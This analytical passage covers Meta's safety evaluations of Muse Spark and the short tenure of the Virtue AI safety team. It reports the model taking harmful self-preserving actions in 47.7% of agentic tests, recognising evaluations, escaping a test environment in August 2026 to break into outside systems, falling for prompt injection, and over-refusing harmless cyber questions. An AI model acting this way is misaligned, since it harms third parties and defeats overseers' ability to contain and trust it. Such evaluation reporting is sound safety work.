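Meta rated Muse Spark without safeguards as high-risk for chemical and biological weapons. The model scored well above human experts on troubleshooting laboratory work. Meta and an outside firm, Faculty, also wrote 44 tasks about the points where attackers usually get stuck. With most of its refusals removed, Muse Spark gave at least "possibly enabling" answers on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, 8 of the 16 biological tasks and 12 of the 13 tasks about planning and other practical matters. An unnamed open-weight model, which anybody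 can download, did so on 8, 9 and 12, so an attacker Meta turned away might have found similar help elsewhere. The scores are rough because another AI model graded the answers and experts disagreed about how good an answer must be to make a real difference.

With safeguards on, Meta AI refused 98% of the BioTIER questions, and Meta lowered the rating to moderate.

In cybersecurity, Muse Spark solved 79% of Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, within ten tries. Because of that score, Meta moved it on to the harder tests. The testing company Irregular gave it ten simulated attacks that each required moving through several machines, and it completed none of them in 20 tries each. Meta rated the cyber risk moderate.

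Loss of control was also rated moderate, because the model struggled to pursue a hidden aim alongside its main task. But in Agentic Misalignment, a test of whether a model takes harmful actions for reasons such as self-preservation, Muse Spark took such actions 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta's example limit for this test is 50%. That limit is hard to defend because a model can meet it while misbehaving almost half the time, even though Meta combines it with tests of whether the model is capable enough to do much damage.

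Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. A model that recognises tests might behave well only when it suspects one. In its own follow-up, Meta found that the model's output expressed suspicion of a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. The suspicion affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to release the model.

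Muse Spark was also fairly easy to trick with hidden instructions. On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, 11.7% of attacks on it worked, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.4 and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta treated this as a baseline for later products because Meta AI could not yet act through its users' accounts.

### Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, from June, kept the same ratings for a version that uses several agents at once. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July 2026, covers a stronger model that outside developers could connect to their own tools. For this model, Meta could no longer rule out high cybersecurity risk before safeguards, and rated the risk moderate only after adding them.

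| Test | What the score counts | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles solved in one try | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| CyberGym | Flaws in real software reproduced in one try | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular's simulated attacks finished within 20 tries | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| BioTIER | Dangerous biology questions refused, with safeguards | 98.0% | 97.7% |
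| AgentDojo | Hidden instructions that worked | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful actions | 47.7% | 1.1% |

The cyber scores aren't exactly comparable, because in July Meta tested a version without refusal training, which might attempt more of the tasks. The gains on Cybench and CyberGym are probably too large for that difference alone to explain.

The AgentDojo row is the most useful for judging the Virtue AI hires, because it covers prompt injection, one of the team's specialities. By 9 July, Meta had cut the attack success rate to less than a tenth of its April level. Axios had reported the hires only two weeks before, so the team can't have contributed much to that drop. Meta's existing staff could evidently make large gains without them, though the model still trailed the best rivals at resisting instructions hidden in files.

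### CyberGym

Song had a more direct link to these reports through CyberGym, a benchmark from Song's group at Berkeley. Each of its 1,507 tasks gives an agent the source code of a real open-source program and a description of a flaw in it, and the agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. For example, if a photo viewer doesn't check the image size written at the start of each file, an agent could make a file with a false size that causes the viewer to read memory it shouldn't and crash.

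The checking software looks for a crash, so nobody has to judge whether the agent's explanation sounds convincing. A crash alone is evidently not enough, because 71% of Muse Spark 1.1's submissions crashed the program but the model solved only 59.0% of the tasks. Presumably some of the crashes came from the wrong fault.

Other companies' models did much better. OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber had the highest score Meta listed in July, at 85.6%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, GPT-5.5 81.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 78.8%. Each developer used its own software around the model, which can noticeably affect the score. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.2% in Meta's setup, while Anthropic had reported 66.6%. Small gaps between companies therefore mean little, but Muse Spark 1.1 was almost 27 points behind GPT-5.5-Cyber.

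When Muse Spark 1.1 failed, it had usually found the faulty function but could not build an input that reached it. It succeeded in 73% of attempts when it used a debugger, a tool for examining a running program, and in 57% when it didn't. It rarely used a debugger, so it might have scored higher if it had done so more often.

Meta calls CyberGym the closest available substitute for measuring whether AI can find unknown flaws. It is imperfect because the agent starts with a description of the flaw that a real attacker would not have. Triggering a flaw is also easier than turning it into a working attack, which Meta tested with another benchmark, ExploitGym. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 5 of its 869 tasks within two hours. OpenAI reported 216 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

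CyberGym is a public benchmark, and Meta was using it at least two months before hiring Song. Meta also tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, a university-led framework, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Hiring a benchmark's creator makes more sense for building the next benchmark than for using the existing one. Muse Spark 1.1 had nearly reached the maximum score on Cybench, so Meta could use that test only as a first check, and the same may happen with CyberGym as scores approach 100%.

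### Where the team's skills fitted

The team could most clearly contribute by attacking Meta's safeguards to test them. In April, Meta tested the chemical and biological refusals by applying the same attack templates to every question. It planned to look into attacks that adapt to the model's answers. The attacking agent in DTap, the test platform that Li, Song and Koyejo helped create, already worked this way.

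By July Meta was using adaptive attackers in its cybersecurity tests. On the cyber part of Poly-Guard Bench, a set of harmful requests, attackers got past all the safeguards 1.2% of the time with a single message and 6.9% of the time with a conversation of up to ten turns. For chemical and biological questions, the July report still used fixed attacks. A team experienced with adaptive attacks could have started work on those questions almost immediately.

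Meta also needed its safeguards to refuse fewer harmless requests. In April, Meta AI's default mode refused 30.3% of harmless cybersecurity questions, while Muse Spark without the extra defences refused 11.0%. In July, Meta reported that its model still refused more harmless cyber requests than its rivals did. A security engineer who can't get help fixing a flaw may go to a less careful supplier. Virtue AI had faced the same trade-off between blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones when it tuned guardrails for businesses.

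Koyejo's work on measurement was relevant to the harder question of how to interpret the scores. If a model recognises public tests ten times as often as internal ones, a good public score is weaker evidence of good behaviour. Meta also had to justify its 50% limit on harmful actions and its 40% minimum for refusals under attack. Experiments can't fully settle whether those thresholds are right, but a measurement researcher could work out how often a dangerous model would pass.

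The Virtue AI team was less suited to work on biological risk. It takes biologists and chemists to decide which laboratory step holds an attacker back, and Meta already worked with Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio on this. The Virtue AI founders are computer scientists, so they were better placed to test whether people can get around a model's refusals than to decide what it should refuse.

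Other teams at Meta were also already responsible for much of this work. Meta credits both safety reports to an AI security team and to a team within MSL for preparedness, red teaming and alignment. The Virtue AI team would have needed those teams' cooperation, and possibly their data and computing power.

### The model behind the Muse agent

In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta wrote that its personal agent, Muse, ran on Muse Spark, its "most capable model to date". Meta had released version 1.3 of the model six days earlier. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Wang said its improvements would help with personal agents, so Muse probably ran on that version.

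No safety report on version 1.3 has surfaced. Under the framework, Meta has to publish one for changes that materially increase a model's abilities in the risk areas, while smaller updates inherit the earlier rating. Meta advertised significant gains in coding and agentic tasks, which are closely related to hacking ability. It may have judged that these gains didn't require a report, but outsiders can't check that judgment without one. Meta has since launched a newer model, Muse Wonder, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. No safety report on that model has surfaced either.

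The agent has a separate check called Sentinel, which allows an action, blocks it or asks the user for approval. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta executives worried that if Sentinel asks too often, users may start approving requests by reflex. Sentinel does roughly the same job as Virtue AI's ActionGuard, but nobody has reported who built Sentinel or whether the Virtue AI team worked on it.

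### The August 2026 testing incident

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had accessed the internet during a cybersecurity test and broken into another organisation's systems. The model was supposed to be solving a capture-the-flag challenge. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), a machine-written summary, attributes the escape to a misconfiguration by Irregular, Meta's testing partner. Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed similar incidents.

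The incident exposed a weakness in relying on safeguards that protect a released product. Testers often remove a model's refusals to measure what it can do, so during the test only the test environment can contain it. The model had also looked like a weak attacker in the July report, with one success in 200 attempts at Irregular's simulated attacks, but a real system can be easier to break into than a well-built test.

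In a letter to Zuckerberg that month, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's containment and real-time detection were adequate, and asked how it authorised testing with reduced guardrails. No reply from Meta has surfaced, and its framework only partly addresses these questions. Meta lists an AI's escape from containment as a possible catastrophic risk, but places it among the risks that need more research and sets no threshold for it. Meta also gives a major incident as an example of when it would update a model's safety report, but it is unclear whether it counted this incident as major.

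Virtue AI had gained some relevant experience by building its simulated workplace services. The disclosure came almost six weeks after Axios reported the hires, when the team was at Meta. No source links the team to the test, the misconfiguration or Meta's response.

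## How the arrangement ended in October 2026

On 2 October 2026, Gold reported that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said, "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," and blamed clashing work styles. He added that MSL remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk.

It is unclear from the direct quotation who ended the arrangement. Gold's phrase "letting go" implies that Meta did, though the headline uses the more neutral "parts ways". The next day, 전 used the ordinary Korean word for dismissal, but that article was based on Gold's, so the stronger word is probably just a translator's choice. Meta most likely made the decision, since its spokesperson confirmed the departures. But senior people often negotiate their exits, and the founders might describe the same events as a resignation.

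### Three months or four

Gold wrote that the exit came four months after the team joined, while 전 wrote that it came a little over three months after. The two news reports are 99 days apart, or three months and one week, so Gold's figure is accurate only as a count of calendar months from June to October.

Neither report gives anyone's first or last day. In June Axios wrote that Meta "is hiring" the team and that the founders "will report" to their new managers, so some of them may not have started until July. Meta could have told them of its decision weeks before Gold's story, or kept them on the payroll afterward. An engineer who started in mid-July and stopped working in mid-September would have worked at Meta for only two months. For "four months" to be exact, the team would have had to start by about 2 June, which is hard to reconcile with Axios' wording.

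Meta launched Muse 75 days after the Axios report and 24 days before Gold's, so most of the team's time at Meta probably came before the launch.

### Who left, and on what terms

Meta's statement seems to mean that everyone from Virtue AI was leaving, including all three founders. No published list of names or headcount confirms this, and an individual engineer could have found another job at Meta. When Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025, Wang urged the people affected to apply for other roles at the company and expected most of them to find one, according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). "We need their skills in other parts of the company," Wang wrote. There is no report of a similar offer to the Virtue AI group.

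The financial terms of the exit are as unclear as those of the hiring. Technology companies usually deliver share awards in instalments, so a person who leaves after three months has received only a small part unless the contract promises more. A founder with a guaranteed payment might have been content to leave, while an engineer who had given up Virtue AI shares to join Meta could have lost both those shares and most of the Meta award. Any payment to Virtue AI's investors might also have depended on how long the team stayed, but nobody has reported such a condition.

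It is also unclear who took over the work. MSL already had people working on alignment, red teaming and AI security, so they probably inherited whatever the team left unfinished.

Nothing published shows that the team's work reached Muse, but it could have done so without a public record, because testing before a launch leaves few visible traces. For example, if the team had found in August that a forged hotel invoice could make the agent pay a stranger, and Meta had fixed the fault, users in September would never have seen it.

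Li, Song and Koyejo could answer most of these questions. No statement from any of them about the exit has appeared in press coverage, though they may have posted about it on social media without reporters noticing. They may also have agreed to stay quiet, which is common when senior employees leave with a settlement.

### A clash of work styles

Meta's explanation is plausible, and it is the only one from anyone with access to the facts. The founders were professors, who are used to choosing their own research questions and publishing the answers, but two of them joined a product unit that was preparing a major launch.

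In July, Leiphone described the likely source of friction when writing about Virtue AI's customers. It said that product teams care about how soon they can launch, security teams about where the limits of risk are, and lawyers about who is responsible afterwards, and that these groups have different ideas of acceptable risk. As a supplier, Virtue AI could report a fault and leave the customer to argue about it, but at Meta the team would have been part of that argument.

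Meta's explanation doesn't rule out a dispute over what was safe to release, but it doesn't show that there was one either. Suppose a tester finds, two days before launch, that the forged invoice works once in 300 attempts. The tester wants to delay the launch until the fault is gone. The product manager wants to launch on time with a low spending limit and fix the fault the following week. Both positions are defensible. A company that had this argument every week might honestly call it a clash of work styles, though it would also be a disagreement about safety.

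The timing would have made this kind of dispute more likely. Li wanted safety work to start early in development, but a team that arrives so close to a launch will mostly be doing final checks before release.

There are two reasons to be cautious about Stone's account. First, Meta would probably have said something similar whatever had happened. "Clashing work styles" blames nobody, is almost impossible to disprove and gives a dismissed employee little to sue over, so a company could just as easily use the phrase to cover poor performance, a change of plan or a quarrel over a release. Second, Meta let go of a group, and it would be odd if every engineer in it had worked in a way that Meta couldn't accept. If Stone's explanation is right, it is more likely that the founders fell out with their managers and the rest of the team went with them, perhaps because the June agreement treated them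 as one unit.

Meta had already been a customer, but this counts only slightly against the explanation, because a customer learns little from using a team's software about what its members are like to work with every day.

### An unsettled safety strategy

Gold interpreted the departures as showing that Meta was "still shaping its strategy around AI and AI safety" while politicians in Washington were making new calls for regulation. Gold did not attribute this view to anyone at Meta, but it could point to a cause. If Meta's leaders had changed their minds about how much agent security they needed, or who should do it, the new team would have been easy to cut.

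On 31 August, Stan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta had explored shrinking some teams by up to 60% under a plan called Project OT. Meta cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped. Since Meta abandoned such a large plan within four months, it could also drop a small team within three months.

Song had said in June that AI should add to what people can do, and Hale used the remark "the goal is not to replace humans" as a headline. No one has reported a connection between Song's job and the Project OT layoffs, which might seem to conflict with that view. Meta had abandoned the layoffs by the end of August, a month before the exit became public.

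There is less evidence that Meta's *safety* strategy was unsettled. Meta published its framework for frontier risk in April and still used the same risk ratings in July, after the hires. The August testing incident, in which a Meta model broke into another organisation's systems, gave the company more reason to keep security specialists. Dropping them eight weeks later looks inconsistent, but Meta might have concluded that it needed different specialists or that its existing staff were enough.

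전 added that Zuckerberg has argued that AI companies, rather than outside regulators, should set the pace of AI development, and that he attended a White House lunch for the heads of AI companies on 29 September. This doesn't help much to explain the exit, because a company that wants to regulate itself has a good reason to employ well-known safety researchers: it has to persuade others to trust it. The lunch was also only three days before Gold's report, so Meta had probably already made its decision.

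### Turnover at MSL

People were leaving Meta's AI teams throughout this period. Andrew Tulloch, reportedly one of the best-paid employees in the technology industry, left TBD Lab in September after roughly a year. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on the 9th that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Muse was released, and that the exact reason was unclear. By late October, Rohit Patel, a director in MSL, had also left after eight years at Meta to start a small AI company called Ndoc, according to Press.pl's *Rohit Patel przestał być dyrektorem Meta AI. Od Zuckerberga odchodzą kolejne osoby*.

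Short stays also occurred outside MSL. Emily Dalton Smith took charge of improving Meta's internal AI tools in April 2026 and was leaving by June, as The Next Web's *Meta executive leading internal AI overhaul departs after two months* reported. She had been at Meta since 2015 but held the new job for only two months.

These cases are less like the Virtue AI exit than the dates suggest. Tulloch chose when to leave and Patel left to found a company, whereas Meta said it was letting the Virtue AI group go. High turnover among people with better offers elsewhere doesn't explain why a company would dismiss people it had just recruited.

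MSL was also still hiring. Luke Metz, a prominent OpenAI researcher, joined in August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Metz had returned to OpenAI only earlier that year from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, also Tulloch's previous employer. Prominent researchers were moving quickly between laboratories everywhere, so a departure or two from MSL is not a sign of unusual trouble there.

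Turnover could have mattered indirectly. A recruited team depends on the manager who wanted it, and if that manager leaves or loses influence, nobody else may have a use for the team. There is no sign that Friedman or Fergus left or lost influence. But the Virtue AI founders had joined the parts of MSL where jobs had been less secure. The units that Friedman and Fergus ran were among those that Meta had cut in October 2025, while it spared TBD Lab and kept recruiting for it.

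### Two managers

Li and Song reported to Friedman, while Koyejo reported to Fergus, and this split may have contributed to the arrangement's end. This is an inference from the organisation chart, and neither Meta nor any reporter has suggested it.

The split is unlikely to have been a main cause. The founders presumably knew about it before they joined, and if it caused problems, Meta could have moved one person. Most of the engineers had probably followed Li, so their daily work would hardly have changed. But the split could have made another disagreement harder to settle, for example if Friedman wanted a fault fixed after launch and Koyejo's tests at FAIR suggested that it was worse than it looked.

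### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations can overlap, but each would leave different traces:

| Main cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Clashing work styles | Accounts of disputes over pace, publishing or approvals; Meta hiring others for the same job |
| Unsettled safety strategy | Meta dropping the work or moving it elsewhere; other safety staff leaving; changes to its framework |
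| Turnover at MSL | Founders with new jobs already arranged, or a change in the managers who had recruited them |
| Split reporting lines | Requests for a single manager; disputes between Friedman's unit and FAIR over the team's time |

Whether Koyejo also left would be the most useful fact to know. If Koyejo stayed at FAIR while Li, Song and their engineers left, the trouble was probably inside Friedman's unit, and Meta's explanation would be considerably more plausible. If all three founders left at once, Meta's explanation would require two units to have found them hard to work with. That is possible, but a decision higher up or an agreement covering the whole group would explain their departure more simply.

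The date of the decision would also help explain why the arrangement ended. A break in July would suggest that the two sides had misunderstood each other from the start, perhaps about research freedom or powers. A break in late August would suggest an argument over Muse. If Meta decided only after the launch, it may have wanted the team mainly for the launch, or delayed an unpleasant decision until then.

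### What the team had hoped for

In July Leiphone described the team's aim as "making AI secure and trustworthy for everyone" and suggested that the larger story was AI safety moving from the margins to the centre. The team had cared most about influencing core systems, and in that respect the outcome was almost certainly a disappointment. Even if Li and Song shaped some of Muse's safeguards before the launch, they had little time to see how those safeguards held up against real attackers, the stage at which a security team learns the most.

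The team's stay at Meta was also very short for research. DTap, the test platform that the three founders helped create, had taken 20 months, about six times as long as the period between the two news reports. The team could have finished a round of testing at Meta, but the stay was probably too short for a study of that size.

The group may have had more success with its wish to stay together, because Meta let its members go together. They could in principle return to Virtue AI or start something new, but there is no report that they have done either, and Virtue AI's condition was uncertain by then.

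The founders had academic careers they could return to, but it is unclear whether Song, Li or Koyejo has gone back to full-time academic work. On 3 October, 전 described Song as a Berkeley professor and co-director of the university's centre on decentralised intelligence. Song may never have given up those posts, because Wallstreetcn listed both as current in June, in the same article that announced the job at Meta.
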